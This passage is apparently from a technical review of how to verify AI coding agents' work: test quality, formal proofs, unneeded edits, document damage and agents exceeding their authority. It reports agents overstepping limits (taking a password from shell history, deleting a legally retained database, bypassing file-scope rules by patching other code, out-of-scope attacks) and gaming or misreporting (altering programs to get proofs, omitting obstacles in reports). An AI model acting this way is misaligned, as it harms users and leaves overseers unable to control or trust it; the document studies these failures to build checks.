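The last term, *h*, is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch from the same attempt, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 if its result matches that of the hidden tests. The weights ensure that an attempt with a correct patch always scores higher than an attempt with a wrong one, regardless of test quality.

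Suppose the model has written the faulty discount patch and the set contains eight wrong versions. A test that tries only the value 100 might detect two of them, and it accepts the faulty patch, so *V* = 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. If the model adds an assertion that 0 is valid, the test might detect seven, and it rejects the patch, so *V* = 0.875. The model therefore scores higher by writing a test that exposes its own mistake.

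A further bonus goes to individual assertions. Each wrong version detected is worth one unit (with some adjustment for the type of fault), divided equally among the assertions that detect it. If two assertions detect the same wrong version and a third alone detects another, the first two get half a unit each and the third gets a full unit, before any adjustment. This favours assertions that catch faults the others miss. The bonus applies only if the attempt scored above average for its issue and either the patch was correct or the test detected every wrong version.

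Only a failed assertion counts as a detection. Crashes are excluded because a badly written test can crash on any patch. When crashes were counted too, the share of issues the trained model resolved fell from 43.0% to 39.6%.

To measure the result, they had the model at each stage of training write tests for the same set of labelled repairs, all from issues not in the training data.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong repairs accepted | Correct repairs rejected |
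|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained on examples | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| Also rewarded for correct patches only | 22.0% | 26.0% |
| Also given the full reward | 12.6% | 20.0% |

Both errors fell, so the tests did not become better at catching faults merely by rejecting more patches. The better tests also raised the share of issues resolved from 31.9% to 36.5% when the untrained model still wrote the patches and only the model that tested them was replaced.

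Even so, a patch that passes the trained model's test is more likely to be wrong than right. The tests' precision, the share of accepted repairs that were correct, rose from 23.5% to only 41.7%. These figures imply that about nine in ten repairs in the set were wrong. Out of 100 correct repairs and 900 wrong ones, the trained model's tests would accept 80 correct repairs and 113 wrong ones. If half the repairs were correct, the same error rates would give a precision of 86%.

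The tests were also better at catching the kinds of errors used in training. They rejected 91% of mutants made by familiar rules, 84% of those made by new rules, 79% of those written by a model not used in training, and 74% of natural errors from independent systems. The untrained model's tests rejected only 51% of these natural errors, so training still helped considerably. The trained model's 26% false acceptance rate on these errors is probably a better guide to practice than its 12.6% on the shared set. The paper says the shared set also contained natural errors from several systems and does not explain why the two rates differ so much.

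Detecting every mutant in a sample is weak evidence that a test would detect others. If a test detects all *M* mutants in a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share it would miss is 1 − 0.05^(1/*M*), which is 31% for eight mutants. The choice of mutants matters too. When training used only rule-based mutants, the model learned to write tests that detected all of them on every training issue, but its tests caught only 66% of new mutants. Adding the variants written by Claude Opus 4.8 to the training raised this to 85%.

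The assertion bonus also doesn't penalize assertions that reject correct code. When Mohsin and colleagues added such a penalty in a separate experiment, acceptance of correct alternative repairs rose from 78% to 84%, and rejection of wrong ones did not fall.

### How well do the strongest models separate patches?

A test must reject wrong solutions and accept correct ones, including those that differ from the developers' own. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities in tests written by 12 coding agents. Each agent wrote tests for 619 issues, and the researchers ran them on 82,579 patches from various agents. Each issue had an average of 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones.

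| Model | Fails before the reference fix and passes after it | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches of any agent in the study, but also rejected or failed to give a usable verdict on about half of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones. The last column is strict, because a single wrong verdict among more than a hundred patches fails an issue. Lu and colleagues also removed issues that were easy to reproduce, so the rates on ordinary issues may be higher.

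One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests covered a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. The test failed on the old code and passed with the reference fix, so it would have passed a differential check. But it did not check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, and so rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

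The issue mentions neither the order of the addresses nor the empty setting. The agent invented the requirement for an error. The official tests may have invented the requirement about order, in which case the agent's test made only one real mistake. A disagreement between two tests doesn't show which is wrong, so someone has to check the original requirement.

Lu and colleagues also found that training can improve this skill. They trained a smaller model on examples of test writing, which they chose by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The share of issues with no errors roughly tripled, and the model also became better at repairing code.

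### What does a formal proof add?

A test checks particular inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input. In Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, a programmer writes a specification beside the code, and a tool called a verifier tries to prove that the code always meets it. For the discount function, the specification could require the function to accept exactly the percentages from 0 to 100 inclusive. A proof would cover every value, including 99.5. The faulty patch rejects 0, so no proof could show that it meets this specification.

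The verifier checks the patch against the specification, not the issue. If the agent that misread the issue also writes the specification, that specification may require a percentage "greater than 0 and at most 100". The faulty patch meets it and the proof is valid, but the shop still can't enter a 0% discount. Showing that the patch meets the issue therefore requires both the proof and a separate check that the specification matches the issue.

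An agent can also get a proof by changing what it is supposed to prove. In *DafnyPro*, Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) asked models to add the annotations that the verifier needs, such as statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. The models sometimes changed the program instead. One, for example, replaced the starting value `b := a+1` with `b := a`. Their system therefore removes the annotations from the model's answer and rejects the answer unless the remaining code is identical to the original.

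With this protection and some stored proof hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved 86% of the 782 programs in the DafnyBench benchmark within ten attempts. That is a strong result for a 2024 model, but every program came with its specification, so the experiment did not test whether a model can write the right specification for an issue. Most projects that coding agents work on have no formal specification.

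A failed proof leaves the claim that code meets its specification unsupported, but the claim is refuted only when someone finds an input that breaks the specification. Banerjee and colleagues describe programs that the verifier could prove only after their system removed an unnecessary annotation written by the model, or after the model added an obvious fact about arrays.

Testing remains useful after a proof succeeds, because the specification may leave something out. Zhai and colleagues planted defects in programs, and the programs' machine-checked proofs did not reveal them. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes how random test inputs and code audits found problems that had not been planted, in verified software that an agent had written. Other agents then repaired these problems.

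## How can a check tell whether every edit was needed?

A patch can pass every test and still contain edits nobody asked for, such as the renamed helper in the discount patch. The differential check reverts the whole patch at once, but reverting it one piece at a time shows which pieces the tests depend on.

### Reverting one edit at a time

Goel and colleagues call their version of this idea Delta Residue Attribution. It starts from a patch that passes the task's tests and has four steps:

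1. Replay the agent's recorded edits to find out which step wrote each line.
2. Split the final patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new or deleted file counts as a single unit.
3. Label the step that wrote each unit by its purpose, such as debugging or writing the fix.
4. Restore the old version of one unit, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the tests. The unit is needed if a test now fails and unneeded if all the tests still pass. Repeat this for every unit.

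The result for the whole patch is its necessity precision:

necessity precision = needed units ÷ all units

Suppose the agent has corrected the discount patch's condition in `pricing.py` to `0 <= percent <= 100` but kept the helper's new name in `format.py`. These two changes are the patch's units. The tests cover 0, 100 and 150, and no tested code calls the helper. Restoring the old condition makes the test for 100 fail, so that unit is needed. Restoring the old name changes no test result, so the rename is unneeded. The necessity precision is 1/2 because one of the two units is needed.

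A more extensive rename could score better. If the agent also edits a tested function in `receipt.py` so that it calls `format_money`, the patch has three units. Restoring only the helper's old name breaks the call in `receipt.py`, and restoring only the old call fails because `money` no longer exists. All three units count as needed and the score is 3/3, although the agent could safely undo both halves of the rename together. A score of 1 therefore means only that removing any single unit makes the tests fail.

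The score also depends on the size of the units. A block that mixes a necessary line with an unnecessary one counts as needed, because reverting it removes both. A patch with only one code unit always scores 1 for its code, because reverting that unit brings back the original bug.

### How much of an agent's code is unneeded?

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's Copilot CLI agent with 18 different models. Of these runs, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and the rest came from DeepSWE, a set of 113 larger tasks in five programming languages. The researchers graded the developers' own patches the same way for comparison.

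On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but the ratio falls to 1.09 when test files are left out. The study counts a patch's unneeded units as "extra edits", along with all its test edits, because the benchmark's grading ignores changes to test files. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. On DeepSWE, where the tasks ask for new features, code made up 58% of the extra edits.

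For code alone, the average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. On DeepSWE, it was 0.797 and 0.785. This means about 11% of the code units in an average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded. That average gives every patch equal weight, including the many single-unit patches that automatically score 1. When all the patches are pooled, about 26% of the agents' code units and 33% of the developers' were not needed to pass the tests.

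The tests probably miss some of what the code does, since experienced developers are unlikely to have written fixes in which a third of the code was unnecessary. To investigate, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write probes, short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each probe on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the unit in question, and on the developers' version.

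Goel and colleagues probed 3,559 unneeded agent units and found that 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on an input similar to those in the tests. For 35.5% of the units, the developers' version behaved like the full patch, which suggests that the unit did something useful that no test covered. For 44.6%, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the unit. The researchers call these unrequested changes, although some may be reasonable choices that the developers did not make. The probes found no difference for 11.5% of the units, and the rest gave mixed results or matched neither version.

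Whether agents or developers write more unneeded code depends on what counts as needed:

| A unit is needed if | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverting it makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| Reverting it makes a test fail, or the developers' version behaves like the patch that includes it | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| Reverting it makes a test fail or changes the result of any probe | 0.978 | 0.970 |

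Agents do better under the test-only rule, but developers lead by 4.5 points under the stronger oracle, which also compares behaviour with the developers' version. That oracle favours developers by design, because any developer's edit that a probe shows to change behaviour automatically matches the developers' version and counts as needed, while an agent's edit has to match a choice somebody else made. If any change in behaviour is enough for an edit to count as needed, agents are slightly ahead again. The study therefore gives no firm basis for saying that agents write more or less unneeded code than developers.

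Differences between models are clearer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved nearly the same share of SWE-bench Verified tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23.

The replay traced only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units to debugging steps, and 83% to steps in which the agent wrote the fix. Telling an agent to delete its debugging output, as Mohsin and colleagues do in their audit prompt, would therefore remove little unneeded code from patches like these.

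### Auditing the diff or pruning it with tests

During a task, an agent has neither the hidden tests nor the developers' patch, so it can't run this analysis on its own edits. Goel and colleagues compared two substitutes on SWE-bench Verified.

In the self-audit, a model without tools received the issue and the finished patch, and had to justify each block of changes or drop it. This was usually the model that had written the patch, and otherwise a closely related model. Because the model judged a stored patch instead of continuing the original session, the audit resembles a fresh-session review.

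In pruning, a program reverts one unit at a time and runs the tests the agent could see, which are its own tests and the project's existing ones. If they still pass, the program leaves the unit out. It never removes the last remaining code unit.

| | Self-audit | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code units removed | 1,238 of 13,729 | 863 of 5,060 |
| Precision (removed units that were unneeded) | 65.7% | 46.3% |
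| Recall (unneeded units that were removed) | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Average necessity precision, before and after | 0.924 → 0.944 | 0.936 → 0.975 |
| Patches that still resolve the issue | 98.2% | 89.1% |

These figures use the stronger oracle. The self-audit missed nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code but did little damage. Pruning found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed.

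The two columns cover different patches. Pruning requires a test command that the program can rerun, and the researchers could not extract one for 3,777 patches. For another 450, the agent's tests did not pass reliably even on the complete patch. In the remaining patches, about 12% of code units were unneeded, compared with 17% in the audited patches, which makes high precision harder to reach.

The last row of the table understates the risk of pruning. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had only one code unit, so pruning could not change their code. If those patches all still worked, pruning broke about a quarter of the other 1,027. The self-audit removed something from 1,540 patches and broke at most about 7% of those.

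In most of its mistakes, pruning removed needed code because the visible tests didn't cover everything the issue asked for. Suppose the discount issue also asks for the error message to state the new range. The agent writes the message in a separate block but tests only whether the function accepts 100. Pruning would restore the old message and, because the test would still pass, discard the requested edit.

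A model that reads the issue can avoid some of these mistakes. Among the units that were not needed to pass the hidden tests, the self-audit dropped 40.5% of the unrequested changes but only 14.7% of the changes that matched the developers' behaviour. It dropped 2.6% of the units that were needed to pass the tests.

The audit's precision also depends heavily on the definition of "needed". It rises to 78.5% if need is judged by the hidden tests alone and falls to 16.4% if every unit that changes behaviour counts as needed.

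The researchers removed only the units that both procedures had selected, using 2,344 patches that had been through both. Precision was 67.7% and recall 27.1%, and 98.3% of the patches still worked. This was much safer than pruning alone but left nearly three-quarters of the unneeded code in place. When a person will review the patch anyway, an agent could instead list the units that pruning selects and ask about them, which would keep pruning's higher recall without deleting needed code.

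Stopping the agent earlier is a poor alternative. When the researchers cut each run off at the first point where the agent's own tests passed, average necessity precision on the affected patches rose only from 0.700 to 0.710, because most of the unneeded code had already been written. All these experiments used patches that had passed the hidden tests, so they don't show what an audit or pruning would do to a faulty patch.

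### "Unneeded by the tests" and "outside the request"

Whether the tests need an edit and whether the user asked for it are separate questions. The discount patch, with the extra request about the error message, can illustrate all four combinations:

| | The tests need it | The tests don't need it |
|---|---|---|
| **The issue asks for it** | The corrected condition | The new error message |
| **The issue doesn't ask for it** | The rename, if tested code calls the helper by its new name | The rename, if no tested code calls the helper |

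Delta Residue Attribution doesn't separate the two rows, as a scope check must, because it only separates the columns. It classifies both the error message and the untested rename as unneeded, although only the rename is out of scope. It classifies the rename on the left as needed, although that rename is also out of scope.

The units that Goel and colleagues' method flagged as unneeded overlapped usefully with the units outside every function that the developers' patch had touched. Of the flagged units, 43% lay outside those functions, and the method flagged 62% of all the units that did. Unit size identified them no better than chance. But developers' patches are an imperfect guide to what the user wanted, because a different fix may legitimately touch different functions. The researchers prepared 80 units for people to label as required or over-editing but had not collected any labels,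 so nobody knows how often a reviewer would want the flagged code removed.

In a mutation experiment, the tests that agents added detected 68% of the artificial bugs, so a maintainer might welcome such tests even if the issue didn't require them. But if the issue permits changes only to `pricing.py`, even a useful new test file is out of scope, and the agent should offer it separately.

### Mechanical scope checks

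A program can check some limits on scope without running tests or relying on a model's judgment. For the discount patch, it only has to list the changed files, which include `format.py`, a file the issue rules out. A good explanation of why the rename was helpful wouldn't change the result. But the check would miss an unrequested edit inside `pricing.py`.

The DafnyPro check described in the previous section enforces a finer limit by rejecting any answer that changes more than the annotations. Banerjee and colleagues explain that models usually write out the whole program again because annotations can belong in many places, such as inside nested loops. In doing so, a model could change any line, by accident or for convenience.

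The check finds the annotations with Dafny's own parser, which works out a program's structure. This is more reliable than searching the text for patterns. Earlier researchers had used improvised rules to remove annotations from the 782 DafnyBench programs, which stopped 70 of them from compiling. Banerjee and colleagues repaired all 70 with their parser-based tool.

An edit can be of a permitted kind and still be unnecessary. DafnyPro, for example, removes unnecessary annotations. If the proof still fails without them, DafnyPro puts them back because the model may be able to correct them in a later attempt.

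The same approach works for other tasks where the user permits only one kind of edit. If the user asks for better comments in a Python file, a program can parse both versions, ignore the comments and docstrings, and require the rest to match. Goel and colleagues use nearly the same comparison to separate formatting edits from code edits.

### When the edit is to a document

Documents have no tests to rerun, but the original version is available for comparison. A check of a document edit can follow these steps:

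1. Save the original, and mark which passages the agent may edit and which it must leave alone, such as quotations and citations.
2. Compare the two versions. Any difference in a protected passage is a scope violation, even if the new wording is better.
3. For each remaining change, restore the old wording and ask whether the result would still meet the request. If it would, the change was unneeded.
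4. Check whether the changes that remain have altered the meaning.

If an editor asks for corrected dates in a chapter, a program can check that nothing else changed. It replaces every date in both versions with the same placeholder and requires the resulting texts to be identical, much as DafnyPro removes the annotations before comparing programs. A reviewer then has to check only the dates.

The third step usually needs judgement. In the earlier clinic example, the editor wanted one sentence shortened. Suppose the agent also changed "28 of 40 clinics" to "70% of clinics" in the next sentence. Both figures are correct, but restoring the original figure would leave the first sentence just as short, so the second edit was unnecessary.

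### How often do models damage long documents?

Users can easily miss unrequested changes if they don't compare the edited version with the original. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives repeated editing. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and recipes, and asked for edits that another instruction could reverse. In one task, a model split a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merged them back into one file in date order. If the model did both steps perfectly, the result would match the original.

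The researchers chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits in all, and scored how closely the final document matched the original. A separate program for each field compared the content instead of the exact wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The table shows the results for the three strongest models. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

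| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |

These three models lost an average of about 25% of the content over 20 edits, compared with 50% across all 19 models. Critical failures accounted for more than 80% of each one's loss. Many round trips changed almost nothing and a few did severe damage, so a user who checks only the first few edits and finds them faultless could miss most of the harm. Comparing the versions after every edit would also keep one failure from carrying over into later work.

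Counting entries or paragraphs can reveal deleted content, which was the main damage done by weaker models. Stronger models mostly left the content in place but made it wrong, so the counts still match. Asking another model to rate how similar two versions are is also unreliable. Laban and colleagues compared general similarity measures with their specialised ones, and none of the general measures, including ratings by GPT-5.4, explained more than 25% of the variation in the specialised scores.

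Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. Giving models tools to read and write files and run code did not help, although the researchers used only a basic agent program. GPT-5.4's final score was 68.3% with the tools and 71.5% without them.

The scores reflect mistakes in the requested work as well as unrequested changes. For example, the score falls if a model puts a payment in the wrong category and later loses it. The tasks also asked for extensive reorganisation, which is riskier than correcting a few dates. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), by the same researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure whether users get what they need. It adds that production systems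 can reduce the damage with verification loops, but gives no measurements. Python files were an exception, with an average loss of less than 1% among the strong models.

### Changes that the visible text does not show

Comparing only the text of a word-processor file can miss damage to its structure. If someone types "1." and "2." in front of two paragraphs, the result looks like a numbered list, but Word won't renumber it when an item is added. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document tasks, calls it "destructive editing" when an agent completes a local edit by breaking structure such as formulas, bookmarks, styles and protected reference content.

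*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Word itself to read these hidden properties. Each of its 642 cases checks both the requested edit and what should stay the same, such as the surrounding text, the number of paragraphs or the dimensions of a table. An agent passes a case only if all the checks succeed. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the cases, and the other seven systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%.

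A failure in these pass rates can mean that the agent didn't make the requested edit or that it damaged something else. The preservation checks also cover only properties that seem relevant to each edit, so an agent could alter an unrelated part of the document and still pass.

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) scores the requested change separately from the rest of the document. One score covers the object that the agent was told to reformat. The other compares the contents and formatting of the remaining objects that the evaluator supports, and any difference fails the document. Separate scores can distinguish an agent that misses the requested change from one that makes it but damages something else.

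Their tasks also show that editing is harder when the request is vague. When the instruction listed every formatting change, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got the target object completely right in 62.9% of cases. When it had to work out the right formatting from similar objects in the document, the figure fell to 40.7%. People's success rate also fell, from 50.0% to 34.0%. A scope check faces the same difficulty because it has to know which changes the request permits before it can identify those that go too far.

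## How can a check tell whether the agent exceeded its authority?

The checks for unneeded edits compare two versions of a file, so they can miss actions such as installing software or using someone's password. Qu and colleagues recorded a run in which the user asked Claude Code to deploy a service to staging, a server for trying out changes. The agent searched the user's command history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and ran the deployment, which succeeded. Someone reading the final files could see a password, but not that the agent took it from a private history the user never mentioned.

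To tell whether the agent exceeded its authority, a check needs a record of what the agent did and a statement of what the user authorised. The record should come from the harness, which can log every command and tool call, rather than from the agent's closing summary. Comparing the files from before and after the run also helps, because a script can change files that the command that runs it doesn't name.

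*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits during security work, has a useful format for the statement of the agent's authority. For each task, it gives graders a list of the systems, accounts and operations that are off limits, with any exceptions, and matches each prohibition to the words in the instructions that impose it. *CreepScope* (2026) measures whether an agent can still use a permission after the job it was for has finished, so the statement should also record when each permission ends.

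Suppose the shop's issue now asks for the checkout to accept a 100% discount, and still says that only `pricing.py` should change. The agent corrects the condition there, then discovers that `checkout.py` has a check of its own, which rejects 100 before the discount function runs. The log might contain these actions:

| Recorded action | What the user said about it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read `checkout.py` | Nothing, but the agent has to find the cause of the fault | Implicitly authorised |
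| Edit `pricing.py` | "Only `pricing.py` should change" | Authorised |
| Upgrade the user's test library | Nothing, and the installed version works | Not authorised |
| Edit `checkout.py`, try an order, restore the file | "Only `pricing.py` should change" | Not authorised |

A reviewer who has only the diff sees the one permitted edit. The log shows two actions that the user did not authorise, but the log alone isn't always enough to tell whether an action was authorised. The user didn't mention reading `checkout.py` or upgrading the library, and a check that required explicit permission for every action would reject ordinary work.

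### Stated and inferred limits

Users rarely list everything an agent must not do, so the agent has to infer most of the limits. Qu and colleagues built Overeager-Gen to test how well agents do this. It starts from 101 expert-designed scenarios in 24 categories, such as careless clean-up and bypassed security checks. A program makes five variants of each scenario by changing the request's wording, how clearly it states its limits, the files, the distractions and the traps. A trap is a condition that a program can check afterwards, such as "the agent deleted a file from `legacy`". A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap.

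Every scenario must be possible to complete without triggering a trap. It must also distinguish careful behaviour from careless behaviour, which the researchers check with three scripted sequences of actions. In one clean-up scenario, the cautious script deletes only temporary files and triggers nothing. The moderate script also deletes an old file from `legacy` and triggers one trap. The overeager script deletes two whole folders and triggers two. If *C*, *M* and *O* are the sets of traps that the three scripts trigger, a scenario qualifies when

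*C* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *O* and *C* ≠ *O*

Each script must trigger every trap that a more careful script triggers, and the overeager script must trigger at least one that the cautious script avoids. Of the 505 candidate scenarios, 500 qualified and the other five were duplicates. Running the scripts therefore confirmed that the scenarios worked as designed but didn't filter out any weak ones.

The researchers ran Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI about 7,500 times in total, using six models across the four agents. They turned off the prompts that ask a user to approve an action. For the main experiment, they prepared two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. The table shows the share of overeager runs in Claude Code.

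| Model | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

All three differences are statistically significant. For GLM-4.6, removing the statement raised the number of overeager runs from 0 to 13 out of 76.

The effect was much smaller in the full set of 500 scenarios, where the other features also varied. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs when nothing stated the limits, 12.2% when a project file hinted at them and 11.8% when they were explicit. The 2.6-point difference between unstated and explicit limits could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). Qu and colleagues treat the larger effect in the 76 scenarios as an upper bound because they selected those scenarios by hand. Results from the smaller set were also unstable. Without a stated scope, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of runs on one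 version of it and 6.6% on another.

The automatic verdicts contain errors too. When people reviewed a sample of 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 the program had flagged as overeager. They found no overeager runs among the other 25, but they could see the program's verdicts, which may have influenced them.

### What a stated scope does to a self-check

Qu and colleagues conclude that an agent given a scope statement matches its actions to the text instead of inferring limits. The lower rate of overstepping isn't enough to establish this, because an agent that understood the user's wishes better would also overstep less. Either way, a prompt that spells out the scope may be a good safeguard, but it is a poor way to test how the agent behaves when the scope isn't stated.

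Suppose a developer adds "edit only `pricing.py` and install nothing" to an agent's instructions and finds no violations in 100 runs. The result applies to requests that state such limits, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when a user types "fix the checkout" and expects it to know not to upgrade anything. To test this, the developer should give the agent the ordinary request and show the detailed scope statement only to the reviewer, as *ScopeBench* does with its list of prohibitions.

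A scope statement alone isn't a sufficient safeguard. Qu and colleagues describe a run in which the request set explicit limits and a file in the `legacy` folder contained an instruction not to delete it. The agent, OpenHands with GLM-4.6, removed the folder anyway as "temporary leftover cleanup", along with a database file that the organisation was legally required to keep. A self-check that considered the scope only after the deletion could not have prevented it.

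Nobody appears to have directly tested a scope statement in a self-check prompt. Qu and colleagues put their scope statement in the task, so their figures don't show whether an agent that has already overstepped would admit it when audited.

### Code, file and system boundaries

Agents also overstep during routine programming. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks from 115 real Python projects. The tasks were to write a missing function, move or delete files and functions, or run or test an existing function. The study combined three agent programs (OpenHands, smolagents and Agno) with three models, and also ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models date from 2025.

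| Task | Overstep | Highest rate in the study | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a function | Changed its description | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| Write a function | Changed its signature | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Move or delete | Changed a function's contents | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Move or delete | Deleted a file without being asked | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Run or test | Left an unrequested file behind | 79.0% | 79.0% |
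| Run or test | Changed the system unnecessarily | 53.0% | 28.0% |

The 59.3% figure comes from a measure the paper calls "Body Change", but for function-writing tasks it compares only the docstring, the description at the top of a function, because the agent was supposed to write the code itself. The docstring gave the agent its requirements, so an agent that rewrites it alters the text a later reviewer would check the code against. For tasks that move existing code, the measure compares the whole function. Agents rarely changed a signature, which is the function's name and the inputs that other code must supply.

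Other violations differ in how much harm they do. Many of the files left behind were draft or test scripts, which a user can delete. The changes to the system included installing packages and running `git checkout`, which can overwrite uncommitted work.

The researchers then tried to reduce these violations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. One approach added rules to the prompt, such as to inspect the relevant files first. Another added five special tools, including one that can edit only a single function. In their full method, CODE-KIT, a second model reads the task and supplies only the rules and tools that the task needs.

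| Method | Average violation rate, smolagents | Average violation rate, OpenHands | Failed tasks, smolagents | Failed tasks, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| All five tools | 10.5% | 15.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| CODE-KIT | 6.1% | 12.3% | 23.9% | 24.8% |

CODE-KIT cut the average of 11 measures by 52% on smolagents and 32% on OpenHands, and the agents failed fewer tasks. But the measures include syntax errors, unread files and the failed tasks themselves, so much of the improvement is unrelated to whether the agents exceeded their authority.

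The researchers argue that prompting alone is inadequate, but the results for individual measures are less clear. On OpenHands, written rules reduced unnecessary system changes from 26.2% to 17.6%, close to CODE-KIT's 16.4%. On smolagents, both made such changes slightly more common. CODE-KIT's tools were designed for precise editing and don't limit what an agent installs or runs.

### Three ways to enforce the limits

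In the checkout example, the fix needs an edit that the user has ruled out. The agent should make the permitted edit, leave `checkout.py` alone and ask the user how to proceed. This situation is harder than those in Overeager-Gen, where an agent can always finish without overstepping. All 30 tasks in *ScopeBench* are designed to create it, so the agent can reach the goal only by crossing a limit.

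**A rule checked by a program** can block an edit regardless of the agent's judgment. Do and colleagues tested Progent, which compares each tool call with a written policy before the call runs. For function-writing tasks, the policy allowed changes only to the target file. The agents failed fewer tasks with these policies than without them (29.0% on smolagents and 30.1% on OpenHands), so the restrictions evidently didn't hinder them. But the researchers had written each policy to suit its task. A user who doesn't know that a fix needs a second file will write a policy that makes the task impossible, and the program can't detect that mistake.

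A blocked agent may also look for a way around the restriction. Python code in one file can replace a function in another while the program runs, so the agent could add a few lines to `pricing.py` that disable the check in `checkout.py`. The rule would allow this because the agent edited only a permitted file. OpenHands agents could also bypass CODE-KIT's special tools by using the shell or the ordinary file editor.

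Lists of forbidden commands are especially weak. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub that found 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted actions should be harder to evade, because it blocks anything its author forgot. Rashidi also found that none of the access-control papers among the 39 works surveyed addressed harmless-looking actions outside the user's request, so these defences have mostly been tested against attackers rather than overeager agents.

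**The agent's own judgement** can cover situations that no rule anticipated. The agent can notice that the issue forbids the second edit and stop. But it can also justify the edit by reasoning that one line is harmless and that the user surely wants a working checkout. Self-attribution bias may also make it lenient about an action it has just proposed.

The UK's AI Security Institute observed similar reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. It completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of the simulated runs. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised that the targets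 weren't real.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a very different result for the same model. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. An agent that stays within its limits in one kind of test may therefore exceed them in another.

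Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope or accurately report what it had done (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. According to its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Keeping agents within scope is hard partly because developers also want them to persist. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than before to abandon tasks early, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

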